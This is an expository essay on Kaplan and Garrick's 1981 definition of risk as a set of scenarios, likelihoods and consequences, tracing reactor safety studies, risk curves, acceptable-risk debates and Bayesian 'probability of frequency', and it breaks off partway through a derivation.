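# Risk as scenarios, likelihoods and consequences: the 1981 definition of Kaplan and Garrick

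## Reactor risk studies and the questions they left open

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as the set of answers to three questions about a course of action: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick were consultants to the American nuclear industry. They wrote the paper at the end of a decade in which engineers had made the first full attempt to calculate the risk of a nuclear power plant. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses those plants, still presents the same three questions to general readers in its *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*.

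The attempt came late because regulators had managed without numbers. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a short history for the NRC, describes how the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), judged designs. Engineers used their judgment to list "credible" mishaps, such as a loss of outside power, and designers had to show that the plant could cope with each. The list excluded meteor strikes, which were considered possible but not credible.

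In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated the consequences of a worst-case reactor accident for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Nobody had a method for estimating how often such an accident would happen, and some of the experts the laboratory consulted refused to give a number. The public was left with alarming consequences and no idea of their likelihood. The AEC updated the study in 1965. The estimated consequences were worse because reactors had grown, and a contractor put the chance of a catastrophe between one in 10⁸ and one in 10¹⁶ per year. At the lower end, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe between major accidents. The AEC did not believe the estimate and did not publish the update. When Senator Mike Gravel asked for the document in 1970, the AEC refused and promised a new study instead.

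The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) is usually called by its document number, WASH-1400, among engineers. In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the NRC's historian, Wellock (2021), places its start at a March 1972 meeting between Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, and Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rasmussen warned that the data might be too thin for accurate results, but he led the work anyway. The study took three years and 60 people, and cost about four million dollars.

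### What a probabilistic risk assessment does

Rasmussen's team could not estimate the chance of a meltdown from past ones, because American power reactors of the kind they studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting their fuel. But the chance of an event too rare to have happened can be estimated by splitting it into steps common enough to have left records. For example, anyone who knows the chance of heads on one toss of a fair coin can work out the chance of fifty heads in a row, about one in 10¹⁵, though nobody has seen it happen. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) applies the same idea to machinery.

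The analysts first name the harm they want to prevent, which for a reactor is usually damage to the core, the part that holds the uranium fuel. They then list initiating events, such as a burst cooling pipe, that take the plant off its planned course. They trace the scenarios that could follow from each initiating event and estimate the likelihood and consequence of each scenario. They do most of this with two kinds of diagram.

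An event tree runs forward from an initiating event. The NRC report's example is the break of a large cooling pipe. The outcome then depends on four things: whether the station has electric power, whether the emergency system cools the core, whether other equipment removes radioactivity from the air inside the building, and whether the containment (the sealed building around the reactor) holds. The analyst draws a fork for each, with success on the upper branch and failure on the lower, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 paths. Many of these make no sense, because none of the other systems can run without electricity. Dropping the forks after a power failure removes about half the paths. Each remaining path is a scenario that leads to an end state, such as a safe shutdown or a melted core.

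A fault tree traces a failure back to its possible causes. For example, a reactor's safety systems lose electric power if they lose either alternating current, which supplies their energy, or direct current, which runs the controls that switch the alternating current on. Because losing either is enough, the analyst joins the two with an OR gate and adds their chances of failing. If each chance is 0.001, the chance of losing power is very nearly 0.002. Alternating current can come from the grid or from the station's diesel generators, and the plant loses it only if both fail, so the analyst joins these with an AND gate and multiplies their chances. The analyst extends the tree downward until it reaches pump failures, valve failures and human errors that have been recorded often enough to estimate their chances.

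The fault tree supplies the probability that the event tree needs at each fork. Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years at some plant (an invented figure), and the power then fails with the chance of 0.002 just calculated. The scenario "pipe breaks, power fails" has a frequency of 0.0001 × 0.002 per year, or once in five million years. Rasmussen's team traced thousands of such paths. They added up the frequencies of those that ended in a melted core and got about one melt in 20,000 years for a single reactor, or a chance of one in 200 per year for the 100 plants they expected to be running by about 1980.

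Multiplying failure probabilities can mislead because failures are not always independent. Two pumps that each fail once in 1,000 starts will fail together once in a million starts if nothing connects them. But if the same crew has serviced both wrongly, the second is very likely to fail when the first does. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the AEC had blamed it for the absurd figures of 1965. Rasmussen's team considered it the most uncertain area of their work. They searched for such connections at length and reported that their estimates for whole systems were close to the operating record wherever one existed.

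Even after a core melts, the number of people harmed depends on how much radioactivity escapes, the weather, and who lives downwind. The team calculated this number for 140,000 combinations of the three.

### The curves of 1975

The best-known results are the risk curves. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, from ten to a million, and the vertical axis shows the frequency, per year, of accidents that kill at least that many people. Both scales rise by factors of ten. A risk curve never rises from left to right, because any accident that kills 1,000 people also counts as one that kills 100 or more. For a single reactor, the NRC puts the chance per year of an accident that kills ten or more people at one in 3 million, 100 or more at one in 10 million, and 1,000 or more at one in 100 million. The worst accident in the calculations would kill 3,300 people, at odds of about one in a billion.

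On the same axes as the line for 100 reactors, the team drew lines for air crashes, fires, explosions, dam failures and releases of chlorine. A second chart did the same with earthquakes, hurricanes, tornadoes and meteorites. Some of the comparison lines came from historical records. Others concerned events that nobody had ever observed, and for those the team calculated the frequency much as they had for reactors. The report also gives some of the comparisons as numbers:

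| Event in the United States | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane crash | 1 in 2 years | 1 in 2,000 years |
| Fire | 1 in 7 years | 1 in 200 years |
| Explosion | 1 in 16 years | 1 in 120 years |
| Toxic gas | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 1,000 years |
| Meteorite impact | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |
| Accident at any of 100 reactors | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |

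The summary concluded that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people.

That figure depends on the horizontal axis of the famous chart, which shows only deaths soon after the accident, though radiation can also kill people years later. For a reactor accident with odds of one in a million per year, the team expected about 170 extra cancers a year among the people exposed, most of them within a few decades, for a total in the thousands. At the same odds, the chart shows fewer than ten early deaths, so a reader who looked only at the chart saw the smaller part of the harm. The team did print the cancer estimates, and pointed out that 170 would hardly show among the 17,000 cases a year that the same population would have anyway. They also had no comparable data on the slow effects of fires or chemical leaks.

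In 1974 Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the AEC, told Congress that a major reactor accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Bartel reports that critics objected because the odds of a reactor accident were known much less precisely than the odds in poker, which players know almost exactly.

### Two complaints

One of the two complaints that Kaplan and Garrick set out to answer was that the study's curves showed too little uncertainty. Notes under the charts gave the uncertainty as a factor of four for the number of deaths and a factor of five for the frequency, in either direction, but the chart showed only one line for the reactors. The Lewis Committee, the outside experts who reviewed the study for the NRC in 1978, judged that even the stated margins were too narrow. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

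How much an error in the probabilities matters depends on how the curve is used. Rasmussen's team argued that when probabilities are very small, a result is often still useful even if it is wrong by a factor of ten or more. That is fair for the comparison with air crashes, because the two risks differ by a factor of thousands. It is less reassuring for the core-melt figure, where an error of a factor of ten could raise the chance across the 100 plants from one in 200 per year to one in 20. Kaplan and Garrick remark that whenever an analyst presents a risk curve, somebody asks how confident the analyst is in it, and a single curve does not show this.

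The other complaint was that no list of accidents is complete. A plant can fail in endless ways and any list is finite, so the estimated total may be too low by an unknown amount. Analysing the listed accidents more carefully would not fix this. The NRC report concedes that there is no way to prove the list covers everything, but defends it on physical grounds. A large release of radioactivity requires melted fuel, and engineers know the processes that can melt it, so an overlooked path would probably not change the total by much. This argument is a good one for failures of equipment such as pipes and pumps, but it hardly applies to sabotage, which the team left out of the totals because they found no convincing way to estimate its probability.

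Both sides could soon cite the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of the core melted in March 1979 after a valve stuck open and coolant drained away. Rasmussen's team had shown that small leaks of this kind mattered more than most engineers thought. But the team had analysed plants of other designs, and had not listed a scenario in which operators misread their instruments and switched off pumps they needed, as happened at Three Mile Island. Kaplan and Garrick, who submitted their paper in July 1980, accepted the critics' point about completeness and proposed adding an entry to the list of scenarios for whatever the analysts have not thought of.

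### Kaplan, Garrick and Bayes' theorem

Both men had worked with such trees themselves. Garrick had written his doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles, on fault trees for a reactor, based on work he did for an AEC contractor, and he was a named partner in the consulting firm Pickard, Lowe and Garrick. Kaplan ran his own firm, Kaplan & Associates, in Irvine, California. In the late 1970s they worked together on practical problems, such as estimating the costs and benefits of moving spent nuclear fuel on special trains, adjusting general failure data to fit particular plants and, with colleagues, assessing how often a reactor would fail to shut down on command. They wrote that the ideas in the 1981 paper had already proved useful in practice, including in court.

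Much of this work relied on Bayes' theorem, a rule for changing one's mind by the right amount. In words: the confidence that a claim deserves after some evidence comes in is the confidence it deserved before, multiplied by the probability of that evidence if the claim is true, and divided by the probability of the evidence overall. In symbols, with A for the claim, E for the evidence, and the upright bar for "given":

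p(A | E) = p(A) × p(E | A) / p(E)

The probability that A and E are both true equals both p(A) × p(E | A) and p(E) × p(A | E). Setting these expressions equal and dividing by p(E) gives the rule.

Someone in 1975 might have found two estimates equally believable, Rasmussen's of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years and a higher one of one in 1,000. The evidence was 200 reactor-years without a melt. The probability of such a record is about 0.82 if the higher estimate is right and about 0.99 if Rasmussen's is right. Confidence in the higher estimate should therefore fall from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.82) / (0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.99), which is about 0.45. The record hardly separates the two estimates, even though they differ by a factor of 20, so any stronger conclusion has to come from evidence about the reactor's parts.

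In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) calls the theorem the definition of logical thinking, though he admits that many statisticians consider it true but of little use.

*The Words of Risk Analysis* is the text of a talk Kaplan gave to the Society for Risk Analysis, whose journal, *Risk Analysis*, had published the 1981 paper in its first issue. The talk was about the field's trouble with its own vocabulary. Kaplan recalled that the Society, when it was new, set up a committee to define "risk". The committee worked for four years and gave up. Its final report suggested that it might be better not to define the word and to let authors each use it in their own way, as long as they explained clearly what that way was.

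## Risk as a list of scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

Kaplan and Garrick did define the word. They began by separating risk from uncertainty and from hazard, which people often confuse with it.

Risk requires some possible loss as well as uncertainty. Kaplan and Garrick write this as "risk = uncertainty + damage", where the plus sign means "together with". Suppose a rich relative has left you everything, and you won't know whether you will receive one million dollars or two until the auditors finish their work. You are uncertain, but you would hardly say that you face a risk, because neither outcome would hurt you.

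A hazard is a source of danger, and it exists whether or not anyone goes near it. The ocean is a hazard. Crossing it in a rowboat carries great risk, while crossing it on the liner Queen Elizabeth carries a small one, because the ship is a safeguard. This gives a second equation, "risk = hazard / safeguards". Adding safeguards makes the fraction smaller but never zero, which matches Kaplan and Garrick's view that risk is never zero. Awareness is also a safeguard, because a driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner is in less danger from it than one who does not.

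If knowledge changes a risk, two people can face the same object and both be right to judge its risk differently. In Los Angeles, some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. Before he found out, the man would have said there was no risk in reaching for his mail, while anyone who knew about the snake would have called it very risky. Kaplan and Garrick conclude that risk is relative to the observer. They dislike the phrase "perceived risk" because it suggests that there is also an absolute risk. They write that whenever someone tries to pin down the absolute risk, it turns out to be somebody else's perceived risk.

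The snake in the mailbox is a hazard, and it would have bitten the man whatever he believed. The risk depends on what the observer knows, but it is not a matter of taste, because Kaplan and Garrick also hold that two rational people with the same evidence must assess a risk identically. The man and the onlookers disagreed only because they knew different things, so a warning from the onlookers would have ended the disagreement.

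### The set of triplets

Someone who analyzes a risk is trying to foresee what will happen if people take a certain course of action, or take none. The answers to the three questions fill one row of a table: a scenario (s), its probability (p) and the damage it does (x). The risk is the whole table. In symbols:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, ..., N

The curly brackets mean "the set of", and N is the number of scenarios the analysts have listed. Kaplan and Garrick call this their first-level definition because they later replace each probability with a curve and add an entry for scenarios nobody has thought of.

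Each row stands for a category of scenarios. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many sizes, each with slightly different damage. The categories must not overlap, or the analyst will count the same event twice. Since every row describes a departure from a plan, Kaplan later advised analysts to start by writing a very clear description of the plan, which he called S₀, the as-planned scenario.

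A footnote in the 1981 paper also defines hazard formally as the set of doublets H = {(sᵢ, xᵢ)}, which is the set of triplets with the probabilities removed. It lists what could happen and how bad it would be, but not how likely it is. This definition does not quite match the earlier fraction. Lifeboats, for example, do not make a ship less likely to sink, but they reduce the number of people who drown. In the fraction they count as a safeguard and leave the hazard unchanged, whereas under the footnote's definition they reduce the hazard because they change x. The set of triplets avoids this problem because it records changes in either likelihood or consequence.

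### From the table to a curve

This example uses invented numbers for a small warehouse to show how to calculate the risk curve from the table. The table lists four scenarios in order of increasing damage. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that at most one of them happens in any year.

| Scenario | Probability per year | Damage (thousands of dollars) | Probability of at least this much damage |
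|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking roof | 0.05 | 1 | 0.0621 |
| Burst pipe | 0.01 | 10 | 0.0121 |
| Fire in one room | 0.002 | 100 | 0.0021 |
| Fire that destroys the building | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.0001 |

The analyst fills in the last column from the bottom up. Only one scenario causes damage of 1,000 or more, so the bottom entry is 0.0001. Two scenarios cause damage of 100 or more, and their probabilities add up to 0.0001 + 0.002 = 0.0021. Adding the burst pipe gives 0.0121, and adding the leaking roof gives 0.0621, which is the probability of any damage. In roughly 94 years out of 100, everything goes to plan.

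Plotting the last column against the damage produces a staircase that descends from left to right. The probability of losing at least 5,000 dollars is 0.0121, the same as the probability of losing at least 10,000, because no scenario in the table falls between the two. Real leaks and fires can cause losses between those listed, so Kaplan and Garrick treat the staircase as an approximation and draw a smooth line through it, which they call the risk curve. When both scales rise by factors of ten, as in the charts of the *Reactor Safety Study*, the curve levels off on the left at the probability of any damage at all, bends downward, and drops away on the right at the largest possible damage.

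The average loss in the table is the sum of each damage multiplied by its probability, which is 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.45, or 450 dollars a year. On ordinary scales, this is the area under the staircase. A company with 100,000 such warehouses could budget for a loss of about 450 dollars a year on each. But the owner of a single warehouse will usually lose nothing in a year, and otherwise between a thousand and a million dollars, so the loss will never equal the average.

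### Probability times consequence

Many engineers define risk as this average. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, uses it as the primary definition but describes the set of triplets as more general. Kaplan and Garrick consider the formula "probability times consequence" misleading and prefer "probability and consequence".

Suppose one design for a machine has a 0.1 chance of losing 10, and another has a 0.0001 chance of losing 10,000. Multiplying likelihood by consequence gives an expected loss of 1 for both, so the two risks are equal by this measure. But a firm with 100 in the bank would survive a loss of 10 and be ruined by a loss of 10,000.

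When there are several scenarios, the product becomes the mean of the risk curve, and the mean does not show which scenarios the risk comes from. TU Delft likewise notes that the single value given by its own primary definition does not indicate whether many small accidents or a few severe ones dominate. In the warehouse, the fire in one room contributes 0.2 of the 0.45, twice as much as the fire that destroys the building. An owner who knew only the total could not tell where to spend money first.

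Kaplan and Garrick therefore write that the risk is the curve and not its mean, because a single number "is not a big enough concept". They add that one curve is not enough either, because a family of curves is needed to show how sure the analyst is. By 1997, Kaplan was saying that risk is not a curve, and that only the set of triplets is always big enough. One good reason to prefer the set is that a curve doesn't show which scenarios it covers. If the warehouse faced floods instead of fires, with the same probabilities and damages, its risk curve would be the same even though sprinklers would no longer help.

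The average is easier to defend as a decision rule, because averages can be added together and curves do not always combine so well. Safety authorities often use an FN curve, a risk curve that plots frequency (F) against number of deaths (N), like those of 1975. They draw a criterion line on the diagram and reject any installation whose curve rises above it. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that this practice is inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions.

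Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, consider a criterion line of 1/n, under which accidents with n or more deaths may happen at most 1/n times a year. The limit is therefore 0.1 times a year for 10 or more deaths and 0.01 for 100 or more. One installation has 0.1 accidents a year that kill 10 people each, and another has 0.01 accidents a year that kill 100 people each. Both curves just touch the line, so both installations are just tolerable. If the two are treated as one system and their allowances are added, the line becomes 2/n. Accidents with 10 or more deaths then happen 0.11 times a year, against an allowance of 0.2. The combined system uses only 55 percent of its allowance at 10 deaths and 50 percent at 100, so it appears comfortably safe although neither installation has changed.

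The paradox gets worse if both frequencies are 50% higher. Each installation then fails the test set by the line, but the pair passes, so an owner could get two dangerous plants approved by filing a single application for both. Using expected deaths avoids this problem. In the original case, each installation kills an average of one person a year and the two together kill two, and the verdict is the same whether they are assessed separately or together.

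This is an argument against using a curve as a pass-or-fail test, which Kaplan and Garrick did not propose. It does not undermine the curve as a description of risk. But choices made by inspecting curves can easily be inconsistent too.

Deciding by an average also does not require treating the two machine designs alike. Evans and Verlander recommend minimizing expected disutility, which is the average of a number for how bad each outcome is. That number can grow faster than the damage itself. If it grows with the square of the loss, the first design scores 0.1 × 10² = 10 and the second scores 0.0001 × 10,000² = 10,000, which makes the second a thousand times worse. The complaint that averaging equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance therefore holds for the plain product of likelihood and loss, but not for an expected disutility of this kind.

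Kaplan and Garrick knew of this option and gave the formula for it:

U = −∫ u(x) (dP/dx) dx

Here P is the risk curve and u(x) is the utility function, which assigns a value to each level of damage. The curve falls as damage rises, so its slope is negative, and the minus sign turns the slope into the probability of damage close to x. For a table such as the warehouse's, the integral is the sum of each probability times the value of its damage. Kaplan and Garrick accept that such scores can be ranked, "but only at the cost of a great loss of information". They suggest that it might be better to show the curves to the person deciding, say how much more the safer design costs, and ask them whether it is worth the money.

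The loss of information is a weaker objection than it sounds, because an analyst needs the probabilities and damages to calculate an expected utility and can keep them afterward. Any choice between two designs also reduces everything known about them to a yes or a no. It matters more whose values go into the score. Thoma (2024), in *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Risky Health Interventions*, raises this problem in health economics, where analysts compare treatments by their expected cost per health-adjusted year of life. Thoma argues that this imposes risk neutrality on patients who may not be risk neutral. A patient may well prefer five more years for certain to an even chance of ten years or none, although both average five years. An analyst can avoid making that choice for the patient by reporting the table rather than only the score.

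### Several kinds of damage, and curves that cross

The warehouse table measures all damage in dollars, but most accidents do several kinds of harm. Kaplan gives the example of a fire or explosion that costs 100,000 dollars, injures two people, causes environmental problems and embarrasses the company. Converting all of this to dollars would require putting a price on an injury. The definition does not require this conversion, because x can be a vector, a list of separate numbers.

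When scenarios involve more than one kind of damage, the analyst can no longer sort them from mild to severe. If one accident destroys more property and another injures more people, neither ranks as more severe. With two kinds of damage, the risk curve becomes a risk surface. Its height at any point is the probability that both kinds of damage exceed their levels at that point.

Kaplan and Garrick give an example in a table from a hearing on the transport of spent nuclear fuel by rail. The rows give a number of people and the columns a dose of radiation, and each entry is the probability that an accident during the shipment exposes at least that many people to at least that dose. The probability that one person or more receives at least the smallest dose in the table is about 12 in a million. The probability that 1,000 people or more each receive at least a million times that dose is about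 4 in a billion. Readers concerned mostly with mass exposure can use different parts of the table from those concerned mostly with severe exposure.

Even when there is only one kind of damage, we cannot always say which of two risks is greater. If one risk curve lies below another along its whole length, anyone who prefers less damage to more will prefer the lower curve. But the curves of the two machine designs cross. The first is higher for losses up to 10, and the second is higher from there to 10,000. Kaplan and Garrick call such risks "not linearly comparable", meaning that they cannot be placed in order on a line as weights or lengths can. The choice between the designs depends on how much worse the chooser considers a large loss than a small one, which the triplets do not include.

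### Why no risk is acceptable by itself

People in the nuclear debate had asked for years how much risk is acceptable. Kaplan and Garrick suspected that this was the wrong question because it had been debated for so long with so little success. Answering it requires ranking risks from small to large, which is impossible when their curves cross. Kaplan and Garrick's main objection, however, was that "in isolation, no risk is acceptable," because nobody has a reason to accept a risk on its own.

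A rational person accepts a risk only for the benefits that come with it. Even then, the risk is unacceptable if the person could get the same benefit with less risk or reduce the risk cheaply. A much larger risk can be acceptable if it brings a large enough benefit or saves enough money. The alternatives also include spending outside the project, because money spent on a safer design might have prevented more harm if spent on safer cars or cleaner drinking water.

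If sprinklers halved the probability of both kinds of fire in the warehouse, the expected damage would fall by 0.15, or 150 dollars a year. If the sprinklers cost 100 dollars a year, they would pay for themselves on average, and an owner who left them out would be running an unacceptable risk. If they cost 10,000 dollars a year, an owner could reasonably go without them. The table of triplets for the warehouse without sprinklers is the same in both cases, so the table alone cannot determine whether the risk is acceptable.

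Kaplan and Garrick conclude that the acceptable risk is the one that comes with the best option, and that all other risks are unacceptable, even if they are smaller. In his later talk, Kaplan applied this to regulators, who he thought made their work harder by setting "speed limits", such as a maximum number of parts per million of a pollutant. They try to choose a limit that will force companies to make the best decision for the community, but they don't analyze that decision, and he called it next to impossible to choose the right limit without doing so. He wanted them to ask which option is best.

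The argument is convincing for the person in the rowboat, who gets both the benefit and the danger of the crossing. It is less convincing when a factory's owners collect the profits and its neighbors breathe the fumes, because the best mix of costs, benefits and risks for the owners may be a bad one for the neighbors. Kaplan acknowledged that people affected in different ways will value the outcomes differently, and he assigned regulators to represent the community as a whole. But a limit on risk can also protect a minority from the community, because it prevents anyone from being exposed to more than a certain amount of risk, however much others would gain.

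A decision maker can combine limits with a comparison of options. *Risk Analysis and Decision Theory* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2015) describes a procedure in which the decision maker first discards every option that fails a threshold, then picks the best of those that remain. This departs from the 1981 rule, since the discarded options might include the one with the best overall mix. Whether that is a defect depends on whether the people the thresholds protect have a claim that benefits to others should not override.

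### The missing question about preferences

So far, the decision maker's values have come in only after the table is finished. In *The Kaplan and Garrick Definition of Risk and its Application to Managerial Decision Problems*, a working paper of the Defense Resources Management Institute, Wall (2011) argues that this is too late. He adds a fourth question, about what the decision maker prefers, and claims that "without knowledge of decision maker preference there is no risk". He replaces the triplet of a scenario, its probability and its outcome with {Y, P_Y, v(Y)}, which consists of an outcome, its probability and its value to the decision maker, given by the payoff function v.

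The example of the rich relative shows why someone might think so. According to Kaplan and Garrick, an heir who receives either one million dollars or two faces no risk, because neither outcome is a loss. But an heir who has already signed a contract to buy a house for a million and a half could well regard the smaller sum as a disaster. The amounts and probabilities are the same for both heirs, but only the second is at risk. Managers are often in this position, because a modest profit may count as success in one company and failure in another. In a reactor study the problem is easy to miss, since everyone agrees that deaths are damage.

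However, the objection is only partly right about what the 1981 paper leaves out. Kaplan and Garrick leave preferences out of the triplets but include them in their account of decisions, where they use a utility function and ask whether a safer design is worth its price "to you". They also insist that risk analysis always serves a decision that involves costs and benefits as well as risk. Kaplan later explained that a decision needs a set of options, an evaluation of each option's outcomes, and a value judgment on each outcome, and that the risk assessment supplies only the evaluation of outcomes.

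Borgonovo and colleagues show formally that this division holds. In decision theory, an "act" is a rule that assigns a consequence to every state the world might be in, and they prove that an act corresponds exactly to a hazard in the sense of the 1981 footnote. They illustrate this with a regulator who must decide whether to license a nuclear plant. Licensing brings society a benefit a if the plant runs safely, and a − c if it fails, where c is the cost of the failure. Refusing the license brings a benefit b in every case. Each option is a set of doublets, and adding probabilities turns each set into a risk. The regulator needs a utility function only to rank the two options by expected utility. On this account, a risk can exist before anyone states how they would trade one outcome against another, so Wall's claim is too strong.

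But somebody had to decide what a, b and c should include. Kaplan and Garrick describe x as the "consequence or evaluation measure" of a scenario, and an evaluation requires some view of what is good or bad. The triplets therefore depend on a judgment about which outcomes count as damage, but not on a judgment about how much of one kind of damage is worth accepting to avoid another. A plant's owners, neighbors and regulator can use the same table while they disagree about what to do, as long as they agree on what kinds of damage belong in it.

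## Uncertainty shown as a family of probability curves

In Kaplan and Garrick's usage, the height of a risk curve is a probability, which already expresses confidence. They still saw a valid point in asking how confident an analyst is in the curve, because the curve does not show how much evidence is behind it. One analyst might put the chance of a fire at 1 in 1,000 after studying the records of thousands of warehouses, while another might guess the same number and draw the same curve. To show the difference between them, Kaplan and Garrick separated two ideas that are both called probability.

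### Frequency and probability

People had argued for about 200 years over what probability means. One school held that it is the result of repeated experiments, and the other that it expresses a state of knowledge. Kaplan and Garrick say that both schools are right but are talking about different things, which should have different names. A frequency is how often something happens in repeated trials. They regard it as an objective, measurable number, even if the trials lie in the future or exist only in a thought experiment. A probability is a number for how sure someone is, given what they know.

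To put a number on a state of mind, Kaplan and Garrick define a scale of confidence using a lottery basket. The basket holds well-mixed coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000, and you are about to draw one blindfolded. They call your degree of confidence that its number will be 632 or lower "probability 0.632". If you give your horse a probability of 0.632 of winning tomorrow's race, you mean that you are as confident it will win as you are that you will draw 632 or lower. This probability has a clear meaning even though the race happens only once and so has no frequency.

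The scale assumes that people can compare any two uncertain statements and say which is more likely, or that they are equally likely. This is a demanding assumption, because someone who knows nothing about horses may have no idea whether this horse is a better prospect than the coupon.

Another way to define the scale is through betting, where your probability for an event is the price you would pay for a ticket worth one dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Aven (2019), in *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, rejects this definition because it mixes uncertainty with value judgments. For example, a person who cannot afford to lose the money may offer less for the ticket than an equally confident person who can. Aven prefers the comparison with a random draw, which avoids the problem because no money changes hands.

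Kaplan and Garrick use a coin to show how frequency and probability fit together. If someone asks how probable heads is on the next toss, the answer is a single number. If they plan to toss the coin 10,000 times and ask what fraction of the tosses will be heads, nobody knows the fraction yet. The answer is then a probability curve over all the possible fractions, high where a fraction is credible and low where it is not. The curve also answers the question about the next toss. With φ for the fraction of heads and p(φ) for the height of the curve:

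P(heads on the next toss) = ∫ φ p(φ) dφ

This is the average of the possible fractions, weighted by how probable each one is.

You cannot recover the curve from the single number. Suppose you have an ordinary coin that you are sure lands heads half the time, and a trick coin that lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, but you have no idea which. The probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 for both. If you toss each coin once and both land heads, the probability for the ordinary coin stays at 0.5. For the trick coin, Bayes' theorem raises the probability that it favors heads from 0.5 to 0.9, so the probability of heads on the next toss becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Being "confident in a probability" can therefore mean that new evidence would not change it much.

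### The second-level definition

Kaplan and Garrick apply the same idea to risk. They imagine taking a course of action many, many times and then counting how often each scenario occurred. The count gives a frequency φᵢ for each scenario sᵢ. Nobody has done the experiment, so the analysts do not know φᵢ, and they describe what they do know with a probability curve pᵢ(φᵢ). The set of triplets becomes:

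R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ(φᵢ), xᵢ)}

This is the second-level definition of risk. Kaplan and Garrick call its way of stating likelihood "probability of frequency". If the analysts are also unsure about the damage, they replace xᵢ with a probability curve. If their doubts about frequency and damage are connected, they use one joint curve.

Kaplan's *The Words of Risk Analysis* lists three formats for expressing likelihood. A frequency is enough when a situation repeats and the question is how often the scenario occurs. A probability suits a "one shot" situation such as a mission to Mars, where the analyst states a degree of confidence that the mission will succeed. Probability of frequency applies when the situation repeats, or the analyst can imagine it repeating, but nobody has yet observed the frequency. Kaplan considered this format the most general and by far the most useful.

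He illustrated them with experiments on laboratory animals. If researchers dose a group of animals with a substance and count how many fall ill, the result is a frequency. If they are about to dose one animal, they can state a probability that it will fall ill. If they are considering dosing a population, they need a probability curve over the fraction that would fall ill.

At low doses that curve may be very wide. Suppose none of 100 mice falls ill. The true fraction of mice that fall ill is then very unlikely to be one in ten, because the chance of seeing no illness would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. But the result fits one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 almost equally well, because the chance of seeing no illness is 0.90 at one in 1,000 and 0.99 at one in 10,000. Kaplan advises using the wide curve in the decision unless there is other evidence.

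### The frequency of a turbine trip

Kaplan and Garrick explain how to find pᵢ(φᵢ) using the example of a turbine trip, an automatic shutdown of the turbine that drives a power plant's generator. The analyst wants to know how often this happens at one plant, and uses Bayes' theorem to combine general knowledge of the turbine and of how the plant operates, the plant's own record, and the records of similar plants. The analyst starts with a prior, the curve drawn before seeing the evidence, multiplies its height at each frequency by the probability of the evidence given that frequency, and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

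The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the analyst uses general knowledge and the records of other plants to choose a gamma curve, whose height is proportional to φᵃ⁻¹e^(−bφ), where a is the shape and b the rate. With a shape of 2 and a rate of 4 years, the mean is a/b = 0.5 trips a year, and the analyst is 90% confident that the true frequency lies between about 0.09 and 1.19 trips a year.

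The plant's own record then shows 3 trips in 2 years. If trips occur independently at a constant frequency φ, the chance of exactly k trips in T years is:

p(k | φ) = (φT)ᵏ e^(−φT) / k!

If trips occur at a frequency of φ per year, the probability of 3 trips in 2 years is proportional to φ³e^(−2φ). The prior is proportional to φe^(−4φ), and multiplying the two gives φ⁴e^(−6φ), which is a gamma curve with a shape of 5 and a rate of 6 years. The multiplication adds the 3 trips to the prior's shape of 2 and the 2 years to its rate of 4 years, so the prior counts for as much as a record of 2 trips in 4 years.

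The new mean is 5/6, or 0.83 trips a year, which lies between the prior mean of 0.5 and the 1.5 calculated from the plant's record alone. The 90% interval runs from about 0.33 to 1.53. It is slightly wider than before in trips per year, but its upper end is now less than 5 times its lower end, down from 13 times. If the plant had run for 20 years with 30 trips, the mean would be 1.33 and the interval about 0.97 to 1.74. The curve narrows toward a single value as evidence accumulates.

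Records from other plants need to be used with care. Suppose five similar plants have each run for ten years, with 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10 trips, for a total of 25 trips in 50 years. If an analyst treated these as trips at the plant being studied and added them to its own record, the curve would have a shape of 28 and a rate of 52 years, with a mean of 0.54 and a 90% interval of about 0.38 to 0.72. That interval is far too narrow, because the five plants plainly differ from one another and the analyst doesn't know which of them this plant resembles.

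Kaplan and Garrick therefore describe a two-stage use of Bayes' theorem. In the first stage, the analyst updates general knowledge with the other plants' records to get a population variability curve, which describes how the frequency of trips varies from plant to plant. In the second stage, this curve is the prior and the plant's own record is the evidence. For the five plants above, the gamma curve with a shape of 2 and a rate of 4 years describes the variation quite well, so the second stage is the same as the earlier calculation, which gave a mean of 0.83. A full analysis would also account for the uncertainty in the variability curve, since five plants are too few to fix it precisely.

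Kaplan and Garrick propose treating the "other" category of scenarios in the same way, with the fact that none has occurred as the evidence.

### From single scenarios to a family of curves

Once every scenario has its own probability curve, the analyst can build the risk curves. The method is the same as at the first level: sort the scenarios by damage and add up the likelihoods from the bottom. Let Φᵢ be the frequency of damage at least as bad as that of scenario i. It equals the frequency of scenario i itself plus the frequency of anything worse:

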